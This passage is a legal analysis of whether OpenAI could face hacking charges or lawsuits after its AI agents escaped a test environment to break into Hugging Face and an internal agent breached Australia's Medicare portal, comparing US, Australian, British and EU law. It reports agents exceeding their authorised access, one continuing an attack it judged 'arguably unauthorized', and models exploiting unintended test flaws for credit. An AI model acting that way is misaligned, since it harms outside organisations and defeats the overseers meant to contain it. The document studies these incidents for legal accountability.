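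Paragraph (a)(5)(A) would appeal to a prosecutor because it does not mention access. OpenAI set the agents running, and the agents sent commands to Hugging Face. The prosecutor would still have to show that OpenAI knowingly caused those commands to be sent and intended them to do damage, and OpenAI had no reason to want Hugging Face damaged. The agents' behaviour also suggests that damage was not the aim. *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) quotes Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's report, as saying that the agent ran every destructive cloud command in a simulation mode that changes nothing.

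Some lawyers see more promise in (a)(5)(B). Cohen and colleagues suggest that a prosecutor could call it reckless to run a highly capable model on a hacking task with its safeguards off and some outside connection, and they consider this a plausible theory of liability.

There is decent evidence of recklessness. Apart from the missed warnings, OpenAI had reason to know that agents stray from the assigned task on this test. The blog post *Did OpenAI hack Hugging Face or didn't they?* points to the paper that introduced ExploitGym in May, which an OpenAI researcher co-wrote. In that paper, an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.5, captured 210 of the test's flags but got credit for only 120, because it had reached the other 90 through weaknesses it was not supposed to use. But finding another hole in the assigned software is very different from attacking another company.

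Above the Law's *OpenAI’s New Model Hacked A Website On Its Own* sides with OpenAI on recklessness. Joe Patrice compares the test to a crash test with the brakes removed. Developers normally take the safeguards off when they measure hacking ability, and OpenAI tried to contain the models. Patrice wrote in July, before OpenAI published its account of the warnings in August. The comparison is weaker now, because a developer that had already seen models get out of a test environment would be expected to check its containment.

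But even strong proof of recklessness would not be enough, because in (a)(5)(B) the word "recklessly" applies to the damage, not the access. The provision also requires that a person "intentionally accesses" a computer without authorisation, as the text Cohen and colleagues quote shows. On the public facts, their theory fails because of this requirement.

A prosecutor who could prove intentional access to Hugging Face would not need to prove recklessness, because (C) punishes even damage that the intruder could not have foreseen, provided that it also causes loss. If the harm was serious enough, proving recklessness under (B) could turn a misdemeanour into a felony, with up to five years in prison for a first offence. The prosecutor would still have to prove that the access was intentional.

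The theory does work for a different kind of developer. If a security company sends its agent to probe strangers' live websites without asking, and the agent crashes one of them, (B) applies because the company meant the agent to get in and risked the damage.

Alston & Bird's *Autonomous Hacking* (2026), another law firm's note, takes a different approach based on wilful blindness, the legal term for deliberate ignorance. The firm accepts that criminal intent is much harder to prove when an agent does something nobody anticipated, but thinks ignored warnings or disabled safety controls could change the analysis. Under the Supreme Court's 2011 decision in *Global-Tech v. SEB*, the defendant must have believed that the fact probably existed and taken deliberate steps to avoid confirming it. The staff who let the test continue in June may have misjudged an alert, which is not wilful blindness.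 Even proof of knowledge would not be enough here, just as it would not be in the gym case.

### Is this the Morris worm again?

Bruce Schneier, a security expert, asked on 3 August why the authorities were not charging OpenAI under the CFAA, and how the case differed from the Morris worm, which was "also an experiment that escaped the lab".

Robert Morris was a graduate student at Cornell who wanted to show how poor computer security was. In November 1988 he released a self-copying program, or worm, onto the early internet, using a machine at MIT so that nobody would trace it to him. He meant it to spread quietly and use little computing time, so it checked whether each computer already had a copy. Morris worried that system managers would program their machines to falsely report a copy, so he had the worm copy itself one time in seven even when a machine reported one. That was far too often,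 and computers at universities, military sites and medical research centres crashed or stopped responding. He and a friend sent out instructions for killing the worm, but the network was so clogged that they arrived too late.

A jury convicted Morris under an earlier version of the damage offence. On appeal in *United States v. Morris* (1991), he argued that the government had to prove he intended the harm as well as the access. The Second Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers New York, held that the word "intentionally" in the offence applied only to the access, so his sentence of three years' probation, 400 hours of community service and a $10,050 fine stood.

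Both experiments spread much further than planned, and neither was an attempt to steal money. Morris did not choose the individual machines his worm entered, just as nobody at OpenAI chose Hugging Face. His case therefore rules out one possible defence, that the developer did not foresee how much harm the software would do.

Morris built his worm to enter other people's computers and released it on purpose, whereas OpenAI put its models in an environment that it believed was closed. The cases would be closer if Morris had tested his worm on a few machines that he believed were isolated, and a fault had let it out. Under the Second Circuit's reasoning, he would then have had a good defence, because he would not have intended to access any outside computers. The precedent that Schneier cites therefore helps OpenAI on intent, the element that matters most.

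Cohen and colleagues also cite *Bowen v. Porsche Cars*, in which a Georgia federal court let a claim proceed over a remote software update that had unintentionally damaged a car. This case has the same limit, because Porsche meant to send the update to the car and the dispute was about what happened afterwards.

The analogy with Morris would be stronger if OpenAI kept running such tests after it understood that its containment did not work. According to Stanciuc, OpenAI told California's attorney general that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times in testing. Not all of those incidents were break-ins, and we cannot tell from the number what anyone knew in early July. But a developer with that record would find it hard to argue that it did not foresee another escape.

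### Could the model's intent count as OpenAI's?

Prosecutors could avoid the problem if they could attribute the agents' own apparent purpose to the company. There is plenty of evidence of that purpose in the extracts OpenAI published from the agents' recorded reasoning. In one, an agent noted that the group was attacking an outside company with a leaked credential and that this was "arguably unauthorized", but it continued because of its goal. A similar note from a human hacker would be close to an admission of guilt.

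American law readily holds companies liable for their employees' crimes. The Supreme Court accepted the principle in 1909, in *New York Central & Hudson River Railroad v. United States*. A company is guilty if an employee commits the offence with the required state of mind, within the scope of the job and at least partly to benefit the company. It can be guilty even if management forbade the conduct. In *United States v. Hilton Hotels* (1972), the Ninth Circuit upheld the company's antitrust conviction although its purchasing agent had broken company policy and direct instructions.

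If the ExploitGym agents were employees, OpenAI would be in serious legal trouble. They were doing the task it gave them, they meant to get in, and its restrictions on internet access would protect it no better than Hilton's policy protected Hilton. OpenAI might argue that an employee who cheats on his employer's test is not acting for the employer's benefit. That defence seems weak, and nobody would have thought of it if human testers had spent a weekend inside Hugging Face's systems.

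The law does not treat software as an employee, however. The *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, an influential 2006 summary of American law, treats a computer program as an instrument of whoever uses it, not as a legal agent. The Ninth Circuit similarly described Perplexity's Assistant as a tool. EFF notes that the judges found "little to no existing caselaw" on how to assign responsibility for AI agents. The judges could set aside the question of an AI's intent, but a court would find that harder in a case against OpenAI.

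*The Phantom Agent*, a paper by Daniel Gervais and John Nay mentioned in Above the Law, argues that the law should judge intent by how a system functions, not by whether it has a mind. By that test, the agents plainly intended to enter Hugging Face. The best argument for also attributing that intent to the developer is that a company should not escape criminal liability by giving an employee's work to software. But American law has always based corporate guilt on a crime by a human being, and the rule of lenity favours the defendant. A judge who treated a model as an employee would be creating a new kind of corporate crime, which is Congress's job.

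A more modest approach would combine what different employees knew. In *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987), a federal appeals court let a jury add together the knowledge of several bank employees. That could matter at OpenAI, where one team saw the agents' messages, another handled the June alert and others led the response in July, so together they knew considerably more than any of them did alone. But courts have been much less willing to find intent by combining the states of mind of several innocent employees, and no employee here seems to have had even part of the intent. Mondaq's *When AI Becomes the Hacker* says that no human at OpenAI intended to hack Hugging Face.

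### Hugging Face's own claim

Hugging Face could sue without waiting for a prosecutor. Section 1030(g) lets anyone who suffers damage or loss from a violation sue within two years for compensation and an injunction. Loss includes the cost of investigating an intrusion and restoring systems. Hugging Face hired forensic specialists, rebuilt machines and replaced credentials, so it would easily pass the usual $5,000 threshold.

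But the claim depends on a violation, so Hugging Face would also have to prove intentional access, though only on the balance of probabilities. Cohen and colleagues suggest that victims could sue on theories of recklessness or foreseeability. The section does not seem to allow that, and it expressly rules out claims for the negligent design or manufacture of software. OpenAI would surely argue that this exclusion covers a complaint about a badly contained model.

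An ordinary negligence claim under state law fits the facts better, because it requires only that OpenAI failed to take reasonable care against a foreseeable harm. California's AB 316 also bars a company that developed or used an AI system from defending itself by saying that the AI caused the harm autonomously. Independent Tribune's *When AI goes rogue* notes that other defences remain, including that the company's conduct did not cause the injury or that someone else shares the blame. The plaintiff must also still prove every element of the claim, including intention if the offence requires it.

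Clément Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, has said he has no plans to sue. One of the company's cofounders saw no malicious intent behind the attack, according to the law firm Chamberlain Hrdlicka. OpenAI and Hugging Face investigated the attack together, and OpenAI gave Hugging Face's security staff access to its restricted cyber programme. A lawsuit would put this cooperation at risk. It would also let OpenAI's lawyers question Hugging Face about its own security flaws, and customers or shareholders can sue a company that has suffered a breach. Hugging Face lost no customer models, so the money at stake may not justify these risks.

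### Cases and investigations so far

Federal prosecutors have announced no charge against OpenAI over the intrusion, and no federal settlement is public. Hugging Face reported the attack to law enforcement before anyone knew its source. Forlini wrote in July that the FBI had declined to comment. Executive Order 14409 directs the Justice Department to prioritize hacking with AI, but it cannot make up for the lack of intent. CyberScoop's *Hawley probes OpenAI over Hugging Face breach* reports that Senator Josh Hawley opened an inquiry in September. He called the company's decisions reckless, demanded internal communications by 1 October, and asked Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, who is liable when AI goes rogue.

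State authorities have moved faster. In August, Pennsylvania's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* announced a joint demand from 15 states. Alabama followed with a subpoena.

A New York non-profit, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), brought the first lawsuit on 29 September, in San Francisco Superior Court. According to Constantin, LASST accuses OpenAI of breaking California's anti-hacking statute and asks for an order barring the company and its agents from unauthorised access. It seeks no damages. OpenAI says the case is "completely without merit". In its complaint, LASST alleges that about 700 agents took part in the attack and cites AB 316 to argue that OpenAI is responsible for what they did.

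LASST has an easier standard to meet than a federal prosecutor, because California's statute generally requires knowing access instead of intentional access. It is not clear whose knowledge LASST can rely on. LASST also has to show that it may sue, since the agents did not enter its computers. For that, it relies on the state's Unfair Competition Law, which lets private plaintiffs challenge unlawful business practices if they have lost money or property. LASST says it had to divert staff and funds to deal with the hack, and OpenAI will probably argue that this was LASST's own choice.

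California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued in the same court on 16 November. Stanciuc reports two claims: that OpenAI misled the public about its testing, and that it created a public nuisance, a civil wrong that covers conduct interfering with the health or safety of a whole community. Bonta wants an injunction, the surrender of profits and penalties of $2,500 per violation. OpenAI replies that the suit singles it out for a problem that every major laboratory faces. Neither claim is a hacking charge, so Bonta does not have to prove that anyone at OpenAI meant the models to enter Hugging Face.

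## Would Australian, British or European law treat such a break-in differently?

The outcome would probably be the same. Australian, British and EU law each define hacking more broadly than the American statute in some respect, and Australia and the EU can also hold a company responsible for what it tolerated or failed to supervise. But all three still require a human who meant to get in or knew that the entry was unauthorised, and the case against OpenAI over the Hugging Face intrusion lacks one. A few weeks before that intrusion, an OpenAI agent had entered an Australian government website, and the Australian authorities had to consider whether to charge the company.

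### The Medicare portal

Medicare is Australia's public health insurance scheme. Services Australia, the agency that administers it, runs a statistics portal that researchers use for aggregate figures on health spending and drug subsidies.

Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that a minister tabled in parliament in November. OpenAI had asked an internal agent, which lacked the usual safeguards of the company's public models, to research medical spending. The agent tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. It then broke into the Medicare portal between 4 and 5 a.m. on 19 June 2026, when it was still 18 June in California.

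OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident internally by 12 August, after reviewing billions of test and training runs. On 10 September the team emailed an address that Services Australia keeps for security tip-offs from the public, and nobody there noticed the message until the following afternoon. The agency confirmed the flaw on 15 September. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese's office did not hear about it until nine days after the email, and he told the public on 24 September.

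According to the email, the agent found a way to make the server carry out instructions sent through the public reporting page, without an account or password. It read parts of the internal program files and settings, obtained a list of files, and created a small test file and read it back. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patient records, personal information or credentials, deleted any data or kept a way back in. Broadband Breakfast's *OpenAI's Breach of Australian Health Department Website Prompts Rebuke From Prime Minister* (2026) reports that the government also said the agent had accessed no personal information.

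### Access to restricted data

Australia's federal hacking offences are in Part 10.7 of the Criminal Code (Office of Parliamentary Counsel, *Criminal Code Act 1995*, 2026). The most obvious one here is section 478.1. A prosecutor must prove that a person intentionally caused unauthorised access to, or modification of, restricted data and knew that it was unauthorised.

Causing access is easier to prove under Australian law than under the American statute. In *Amazon v. Perplexity*, the Ninth Circuit decided that the user, rather than the developer, had accessed Amazon's computers. In Australia, a person causes access if their conduct "substantially contributes" to it, and more than one person can do that. OpenAI built the agent, set its task and ran it without the usual safeguards, so it could hardly deny contributing. Perplexity's argument that it only sent instructions to a browser would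 also be much weaker in an Australian court.

It is less certain that the agent reached restricted data, which the Code defines as data in a computer "to which access is restricted by an access control system". The agent didn't need a password, and the Parliament of Australia's report *Hackers, Fraudsters and Botnets* labels section 478.1 "Hacking password protected data". OpenAI's lawyers could argue that a server that ran a stranger's commands was not restricting anything. But the definition does not mention passwords, and the public could use the portal only to request statistics, not to browse its program files. A court would probably accept that a system that normally keeps people out of those files is still an access control system if it has a flaw, since otherwise the offence would protect only computers that nobody can hack.

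The case fails on intention and knowledge. Under the Code, a person intends a result if he means to bring it about or is aware that it will happen in the ordinary course of events. OpenAI's staff had asked for research on medical spending, much of which an agent could do by reading public pages. As in the gym case, knowing that agents sometimes break into systems is not enough. The staff also could not have known that the access was unauthorised, because they did not know it was happening. What the security team learned in August came about two months too late to count. The failed attempt on the Institute of Health and Welfare raises the same problem, because the Code also requires intention and knowledge for an attempt.

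The penalties are modest for a company of OpenAI's size. An individual faces up to two years in prison under section 478.1. Federal law converts prison terms into fines for companies, and at the rate in force in June the maximum fine for this offence was A$198,000.

### The test file

The agent also wrote to the server, which brings in section 477.2, on unauthorised modification of data. This offence is much more serious and carries up to ten years in prison. The Code defines modification to include adding data, so even a small test file qualifies. The prosecutor does not have to show that the file did any harm.

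Section 477.2 is also the offence in which recklessness matters, because the person must be reckless about whether the modification will impair access to data, or the reliability, security or operation of data. The section does not expressly require the person to intend the modification. At first glance, the offence appears to cover a developer who runs a dangerous agent and hopes it does no harm.

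However, the person must also know that the modification is unauthorised. Somebody at OpenAI would have had to know that the agent was writing to the server or was about to, and nobody did. Recklessness about impairment is also doubtful, because a small test file is unlikely to impair anything. Sparke Helmore, an Australian law firm that reviewed these offences after the Hugging Face intrusion, similarly expects fault to be hard to prove when a model acts on its own, and expects problems collecting evidence across borders.

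### Can a company's culture supply the intent?

Australia's rules on corporate attribution are unusually broad. Section 12.3 of the Code attributes intention, knowledge or recklessness to a company that "expressly, tacitly or impliedly authorised or permitted" an offence. A prosecutor can prove authorisation or permission through the conduct of the board or a senior manager. The prosecutor can also prove it by showing that the company's culture directed, encouraged, tolerated or led to non-compliance, or that the company failed to maintain a culture that required compliance.

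There is no public evidence that any director or senior manager knew about the portal in June. Under section 12.3(5), recklessness on their part would not be enough for offences that require intention or knowledge.

But that exclusion mentions only the board and senior managers, not corporate culture, and a prosecutor could try to use the omission. OpenAI's internal warnings in late May came about three weeks before the Medicare break-in, and the company went on running agents without their usual safeguards. The prosecutor could argue that this was a culture that tolerated hacking, or at least did not require agents to stay within the law. On this argument, the Code would treat the culture as the company's intention and knowledge, although no employee had either.

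The legal scholar Eric Colvin has defended this reading of the Code, according to the Attorney-General's Department's *12.3 Fault elements other than negligence*. He thinks the fault element can lie in a company's culture "even though it is not present in any individual". The department concedes that legislators may have intended this but takes the opposite view. It reasons that because section 12.3 applies to a company that authorised or permitted an offence, somebody must first have committed one with the required state of mind.

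The department gives the example of a construction company that neglects safety, and a crane driver who breaks the safety rules and kills a colleague. The company could be guilty of manslaughter, which requires only negligence. If a bad culture were also enough to establish intention, the company would be guilty of murder too, although the driver never meant to hurt anyone. The law would then no longer distinguish between murder and manslaughter by companies.

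The department has the better argument, but its guide does not bind the courts, which have rarely had to interpret these provisions. Section 12.3(4) also supports the department's view, because it refers to the employee, agent or officer "who committed the offence". Colvin's reading would still be worth testing in a case where the culture was worse, for instance if a laboratory routinely ignored break-ins by its agents. The government itself referred to the rules' complexity and their "challenges as a mechanism for attributing corporate criminal liability" when it asked the Australian Law Reform Commission (2020) to review them.

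Treating the AI agent as the offender would not help a prosecutor in Australia any more than in the United States. According to the Attorney-General's Department's *Division 12*, companies can commit most offences only through a human agent.

Negligence would fit OpenAI's conduct much better. Under section 12.4, reproduced in the Attorney-General's Department's *12.4 Negligence*, a court can add together the conduct of any number of employees and find the company negligent even if no individual was. Inadequate management or supervision is evidence of negligence. A company in which one team saw warning signs and another kept running the agents is close to what this section describes. But the section applies only to offences for which negligence is enough, and sections 477.2 and 478.1 require more.

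### The decision not to charge

Albanese said on 24 September that an inquiry would examine whether OpenAI could face criminal charges. "There will obviously be legal consequences on it," he said, according to Information Age's *Experts say OpenAI should be charged for Medicare attack* (2026). The Guardian reported on 10 November that OpenAI would not be charged.

The government announced its plans for AI regulation on the same day, but Albanese gave no legal reason. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that he did not directly answer when asked whether OpenAI had avoided charges because it had not technically broken the law. He said the direct implications of the incident were minor.

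Other statements that day suggest that the fault element was the main obstacle. Tony Burke, the minister for home affairs and cybersecurity, said it should never be possible to argue that "someone didn't know the computer was loaded". The government also accepted a recommendation to consider criminal law reform, including a new failure-to-prevent offence. It would have had less reason to do so if it thought existing offences covered the case.

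Toby Walsh, chief scientist of the University of New South Wales AI Institute, argued in September that Australia should prosecute. He called the company's cybersecurity "woeful" and said that disconnecting the computer from the internet would have prevented the hack. Dana McKay, an associate dean at RMIT's School of Computing Technologies, warned that leaving the hack unchallenged would set a poor social precedent. She also objected to calling the agent's behaviour misaligned, since developers build these models to overcome obstacles. These criticisms may well be fair, but they describe carelessness. McKay's point about obstacles comes closest to supporting a criminal case, because a company that trains an agent to get past barriers can expect it to try, but that is still only a general awareness.

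The lawyer Blaine Hattie, however, called AI agents "a poor fit for offences of this kind", because a prosecutor has to prove that the person or company that deployed the agent was at fault. Hattie did not say whether OpenAI had committed an offence.

Prosecutors also have practical reasons for restraint. Federal prosecutors in Australia need a reasonable prospect of conviction, and must then consider whether a prosecution is in the public interest. The harm was small, and the maximum fine for the basic offence would be minor for OpenAI. Services Australia also learned of the break-in from OpenAI, and a prosecution might discourage other companies from reporting one, though OpenAI's delay of about a month in sending its email weakens that argument. A test case would have shown whether a bad corporate culture is enough, but prosecutors would have been relying on a reading that the government's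 own guide rejects.

### The same break-in in Britain

If the agent had done the same to a statistics portal run by the NHS, Britain's public health service, prosecutors would not have to prove that an access control system restricted the data. Section 1 of the Computer Misuse Act 1990 is wider than the Australian offence in this respect because it covers access to any program or data.

A London court applied the Computer Misuse Act strictly in 2005. Daniel Cuthbert, a security consultant, had donated to a tsunami appeal online and feared the website was fake, so he tested it by typing an address meant to reach non-public folders. He took nothing and did no damage, but the court convicted him and fined him £400. An OpenAI employee who had done by hand what the agent did to the Medicare portal would have very little chance of acquittal.

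Under section 1, the intruder need not have had any particular computer or data in mind, so OpenAI could not defend itself by saying that its staff had never heard of the portal. But the prosecutor would still have to show that a person had the required intent and knowledge. Mishcon de Reya's *OpenAI's Autonomous AI Intrusion into Hugging Face* (2026), a law firm's note on the July intrusion, concludes that such intent was apparently absent in that case. The firm sees a possible gap in the Act where a developer fails to take enough care in releasing or containing a dangerous system.

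A person commits the section 3 offence if they do an unauthorised act in relation to a computer, know that it is unauthorised, and either intend to impair the computer or its data or are reckless about doing so. Recklessness is therefore enough for the impairment but not for the lack of authorisation. The maximum sentence is ten years. Causing an act counts as doing it, which seems to help a prosecutor, since OpenAI's staff caused everything the agent did.

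The prosecutor would have difficulty identifying an act that satisfies section 3. OpenAI's staff knew they were starting the agent, but they were authorised to do that on their own machines. The agent's commands to the portal were unauthorised, but nobody at OpenAI knew about them. The prosecutor could not combine the staff's knowledge of the first act with their recklessness about the second, because section 3 requires the defendant to know that the act is unauthorised when he does it. Recklessness is enough only for the impairment, and a small test file would probably not impair anything anyway.

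Parliament added section 3ZA in 2015 for the most serious attacks. It applies when an unauthorised act causes serious damage to human welfare, the environment, the economy or national security, or creates a significant risk of it. Disrupting health services can count as damage to human welfare. The sentence can be life imprisonment if the act causes deaths or injuries, or harms national security. The person need only be reckless about the damage, but must again know that the act is unauthorised.

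Reading some program files on a statistics server comes nowhere near this threshold. But even if an escaped agent shut down a hospital's systems and patients died, a developer who had been reckless about that risk would not be guilty under section 3ZA unless someone at the developer knew that the agent was acting without permission. Prosecutors would probably turn to the Corporate Manslaughter and Corporate Homicide Act 2007, which punishes a gross failure in how an organisation manages its activities and requires no knowledge of any hacking. They would have no similar offence to charge if the outage was expensive but nobody died.

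Britain also has no equivalent of Australia's rule on corporate culture. English courts have traditionally attributed to a company only the state of mind of the few people who direct it. The Economic Crime and Corporate Transparency Act 2023 extended this to senior managers for fraud and other economic crimes, and the Crime and Policing Bill, introduced in 2025, proposed doing the same for all offences. Neither change would matter for the portal, because a senior manager must still have committed the offence.

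### The same break-in in the European Union

These similarities come partly from the Budapest Convention. Australia, Britain, the United States and nearly all EU countries are parties to it, so they must punish intentional access without right. Article 2 lets them limit the offence to people who infringe security measures or have a dishonest purpose, and Australia's restricted-data rule limits it in the first way. Countries can go further than the treaty, but it does not require them to punish reckless or negligent entry.

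Directive 2013/40 on attacks against information systems sets the EU's rules, but each member state writes its own offences. If the portal had belonged to an EU country's health ministry, Article 3 would require that country to punish intentional access without right, at least if the intruder infringed a security measure and the case was not minor. OpenAI might argue that this case was minor, because the directive gives insignificant damage or risk as an example of a minor case. The ministry would reply that control over one of its servers is a serious risk whatever the agent did with it.

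The test file matters less than in Australia, because Article 5 covers deleting, damaging, altering or suppressing data, and adding a new file does not clearly do any of those things.

According to its preamble, the directive does not impose criminal liability on someone who commits the acts without criminal intent, such as a person who does not know that access was unauthorised. But the directive does not define intention, and several European countries define it more broadly than Australia or England. In Germany, a person acts intentionally if he recognises that a result is possible and accepts it. Lawyers call this *dolus eventualis*, and it includes some of what an English lawyer would call recklessness.

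German law gives a prosecutor the best opportunity of the three jurisdictions. The prosecutor would need to identify a particular employee who realised that the agent might break into outside systems, accepted that outcome and ran it anyway. The warnings in May make it plausible that some people at OpenAI realised the risk. Acceptance is harder to prove, because under German law someone who sees the danger but trusts that nothing will go wrong is only negligent. That would probably include an engineer who relied on OpenAI's controls. Internal messages showing that staff regarded break-ins as an acceptable consequence of testing would considerably help a German prosecutor, but a British or Australian prosecutor would still have to prove knowledge.

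Under Article 10(1) of the directive, a company must be liable for an offence that someone in a leading position commits for its benefit. Article 10(2) seems more likely to apply to such a break-in, because it covers offences that happen because such a person failed to supervise or control. That failure would be easy to show if an agent without its usual safeguards entered a ministry's server and nobody noticed for almost two months.

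But the paragraph applies only if "a person under its authority" has committed one of the directive's offences for the company's benefit. The benefit might be easy to show, since the agent was doing the research OpenAI had asked for. The agent is not a person, though, and the employees who ran it did not intend to hack anyone. Article 12 of the Budapest Convention contains almost the same rule and specifies a natural person. Both rules were written for a company whose poorly supervised employee hacks a competitor.

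Member states can be stricter than the directive. Spain's Criminal Code lets a court convict a company even when investigators cannot identify the individual responsible, but only if some individual must have committed the crime. The Dutch Criminal Code goes further and punishes negligence that results in someone unlawfully changing, deleting or adding data, if the data are seriously damaged. The Medicare agent's test file would not meet that condition. An agent that wiped a ministry's database might, even if nobody at the developer had known what it was doing.

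The table applies each provision to the Medicare facts, as if the portal had been in that jurisdiction.

| Jurisdiction | Offence | Fault element | Result on these facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Australia | Section 478.1, access to restricted data | Intention to cause the access, and knowledge that it is unauthorised | Fails on both, unless a court accepts that corporate culture alone can supply them |
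| Australia | Section 477.2, modification of data | Knowledge that the modification is unauthorised, and recklessness about impairment | Fails on knowledge, though the test file counts as a modification |
| Britain | Section 1, unauthorised access | Intent to secure access, and knowledge that it is unauthorised | Fails on both |
| Britain | Section 3, impairing a computer | Knowledge that the act is unauthorised, and intention or recklessness about impairment | Fails on knowledge |
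| Britain | Section 3ZA, serious damage | Knowledge that the act is unauthorised, and intention or recklessness about serious damage | Fails on knowledge, and there was no serious damage |
| EU | Directive 2013/40, Article 3, illegal access | Intention, as national law defines it | Probably fails, but evidence that staff accepted the risk could change this in some countries |
| EU | Directive 2013/40, Article 10(2), company liability | Lack of supervision that allowed a person to commit an offence | Fails, because no person committed one |

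## Can it be a crime to build or release a model that can hack?

It can be a crime to build or release a model if its maker meant it for hacking. A conviction is very unlikely for a general-purpose model that happens to hack well, and a prosecutor would have a serious argument only under British law.

Ordinary hacking offences apply once someone enters a computer or tries to. Tool offences apply earlier, to making, supplying or holding something meant for hacking, even if nobody ever uses it. They also avoid an obstacle to charges over the Hugging Face and Medicare portal break-ins, which apparently nobody at OpenAI had chosen. People at a developer choose to release a model, and they often know from their own tests how well it can hack. The main dispute is therefore about what they made the model for and what they expected customers to do with it.

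### How the tests differ

Article 6 of the Budapest Convention requires countries to criminalise making, selling or distributing a program "designed or adapted primarily" for illegal access, interception, or interference with data or systems. The supplier must also intend someone to use it for such an offence. The article exempts tools for authorised testing or for protecting a computer system. The Council of Europe's *Explanatory Report to the Convention on Cybercrime* (2001), which does not bind courts, describes the design requirement as a compromise expected to exclude most programs that also have lawful uses. Article 7 of the European Union's Directive 2013/40 repeats the design and intent requirements and lets member states exempt minor cases.

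Germany's version, section 202c of its Criminal Code, dates from 2007. It punishes anyone who prepares certain computer crimes by making or distributing a program whose purpose is to commit them. Three people complained to the Federal Constitutional Court that this would criminalise ordinary work. One ran a company that tested clients' security by attacking their systems, another was a professor who gave students scanning software such as nmap and knew that a few of them misused it, and the third used Linux.

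In BVerfG (2009), the court declined to hear the complaints because none of the three complainants faced a real risk of prosecution. It held that being suitable for hacking does not make hacking a program's purpose, so even an especially suitable program is outside section 202c unless its developer wrote or modified it for crime. That intention must also show in the program itself or in marketing clearly aimed at illegal use. The judges pointed to the law on counterfeiting tools, which commentators do not apply to a good colour copier just because it can copy banknotes.

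Section 3A of the UK's Computer Misuse Act, set out in the UK Parliament's *Computer misuse offences*, covers any "article", including any program or data, whether or not it was designed for hacking. It is an offence to make or supply one intending that someone use it for hacking. It is also an offence to supply one believing that it is likely to be used that way, even without wanting this to happen. The maximum sentence is two years. The second offence covers supplying but not making, so a developer that keeps a dangerous model to itself does not commit it.

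Critics worried about the section's reach, and Virus Bulletin's *Guidelines issued for UK hacker tool ban* (2008) reports a suggestion that it might even outlaw web browsers, since a browser is enough to get into a badly protected machine. CPS guidance now narrows how prosecutors apply it. Under the guidance, suspecting that an article will be used for crime does not count as believing it. Prosecutors should also ask whether the developer made the article solely for computer crime, whether legitimate businesses sell it widely, and whether many people use it lawfully.

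Australia's offences date from the *Cybercrime Act 2001* and depend almost entirely on intention. Section 478.4 covers producing, supplying or obtaining data, including programs, with the intention that someone use it to commit a computer offence. The maximum sentence is three years, according to Sydney Criminal Lawyers' *Section 478.4 Criminal Code Act 1995*. Section 478.3 covers possession with the same intention, whereas possession is not an offence in itself under the British section. The intended crime must be one of the more serious computer offences in Division 477 of the Criminal Code, so intending only to read restricted data, the basic offence in the Medicare case, is not enough.

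The American CFAA has no offence of making or supplying hacking software. Its closest provision, section 1030(a)(6), covers trafficking in passwords and similar information with intent to defraud, but a model is not a password. When the United States joined the Budapest Convention, it reserved the right not to apply the convention's article on hacking tools to programs designed for damaging data or systems. Federal prosecutors instead charge toolmakers as accomplices or conspirators. Taylor Huddleston, who sold a remote-control program called NanoCore on a hackers' forum, pleaded guilty in 2017 to aiding and abetting computer intrusions and received 33 months in prison.

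### A chatbot sold for crime

*Horizon 2* (2025), a submission to the Australian government by the charity Good Ancestors, refers to 212 malicious AI services that researchers found on underground markets, including WormGPT and FraudGPT, which generate malware and phishing messages. It also describes Xanthorox, a platform designed specifically for offensive operations.

Tool offences fit these products well. A seller who advertises a chatbot as a way to break into companies has stated its purpose, and the advertisement is the outward sign that the German court asked for. It doesn't matter if the seller only modified somebody else's model, because the treaty, the directive and the British section all cover adapting a program.

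A chatbot that only writes fraudulent emails is a less obvious case, because Article 6 of the Convention covers tools for hacking and interference but not fraud. British prosecutors could use the Fraud Act 2006, which punishes making or supplying articles for fraud with up to ten years in prison. American prosecutors would have to link the seller to a customer's crime or to a conspiracy.

### A general model that hacks well

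A frontier model sold to the public for writing, coding and research is not primarily designed for crime, so it falls outside the treaty's test and the EU's. Its developer may not even have intended it to be good at hacking. Anthropic said in 2026 that it had not explicitly trained its Mythos Preview model to find and exploit software flaws, and that the ability had emerged from general improvements in coding, reasoning and autonomy. A developer that does train a model to hack, perhaps to help defenders, is still protected in Germany unless it shows a criminal purpose. Its position resembles that of the professor, who knew some of his students would misuse the software.

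In Australia, a prosecutor could try to rely on the Criminal Code's broad definition of intention, under which knowing that a result will follow can be enough. A company with hundreds of millions of users surely knows that some of them will try to hack something. But a court would probably require an intention to help with hacking, because otherwise anyone who distributed a popular network scanner would be guilty too.

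The British belief offence is a greater risk for developers. Good Ancestors mentions a 2025 report in which Anthropic described criminals using Claude for large-scale extortion. Executives who read such reports and then release a stronger model may well believe that somebody is likely to misuse it. Under English law, that belief would also be easier to attribute to the company than in a rogue-agent case, because senior people normally approve a release.

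The main obstacle to prosecution is the word "likely". The result depends on whether the test applies to the model as a whole, which someone will almost certainly misuse, or to a particular customer, who is rarely likely to misuse it. The CPS's questions favour the developer, since millions of people buy these models openly and use them lawfully. Hosted models raise another difficulty because customers receive answers, not a copy of the model. Any attack code in an answer is also an article, but usually no employee has seen it and formed a belief about it.

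The CPS also distinguishes circulating a tool to a closed, vetted list of security professionals from posting it openly. Developers that limit access to their strongest hacking models to approved security staff therefore reduce their legal risk as well as the danger of misuse.

Developers sometimes make their own models more willing to hack. The Iowa Attorney General's *MultiState Letter to OpenAI re Hugging Face* (2026) criticises OpenAI for leaving its usual classifiers off in the Hugging Face test. OpenAI had arguably adapted a program for hacking, but only to test it. Testing is not a crime, and carelessness about containment does not turn it into preparation for an offence.

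### Open weights and removed safeguards

An open-weight model is one whose parameters anyone can download, run and retrain. Good Ancestors cites research from July 2025 in which such models complied with less than about 5% of dangerous requests as released, and about 95% after researchers removed the safeguards. The developer cannot recall or patch copies that people have already downloaded.

Section 3A clearly covers someone who removes a model's safeguards in order to attack companies. He has adapted the model with criminal intent, and he may have committed an offence just by downloading it for that purpose. Someone who removes the safeguards because he dislikes refusals, or wants to study the model, has no such intent. Someone who publishes the altered model for others is a less clear case, and how he advertised it would matter a great deal.

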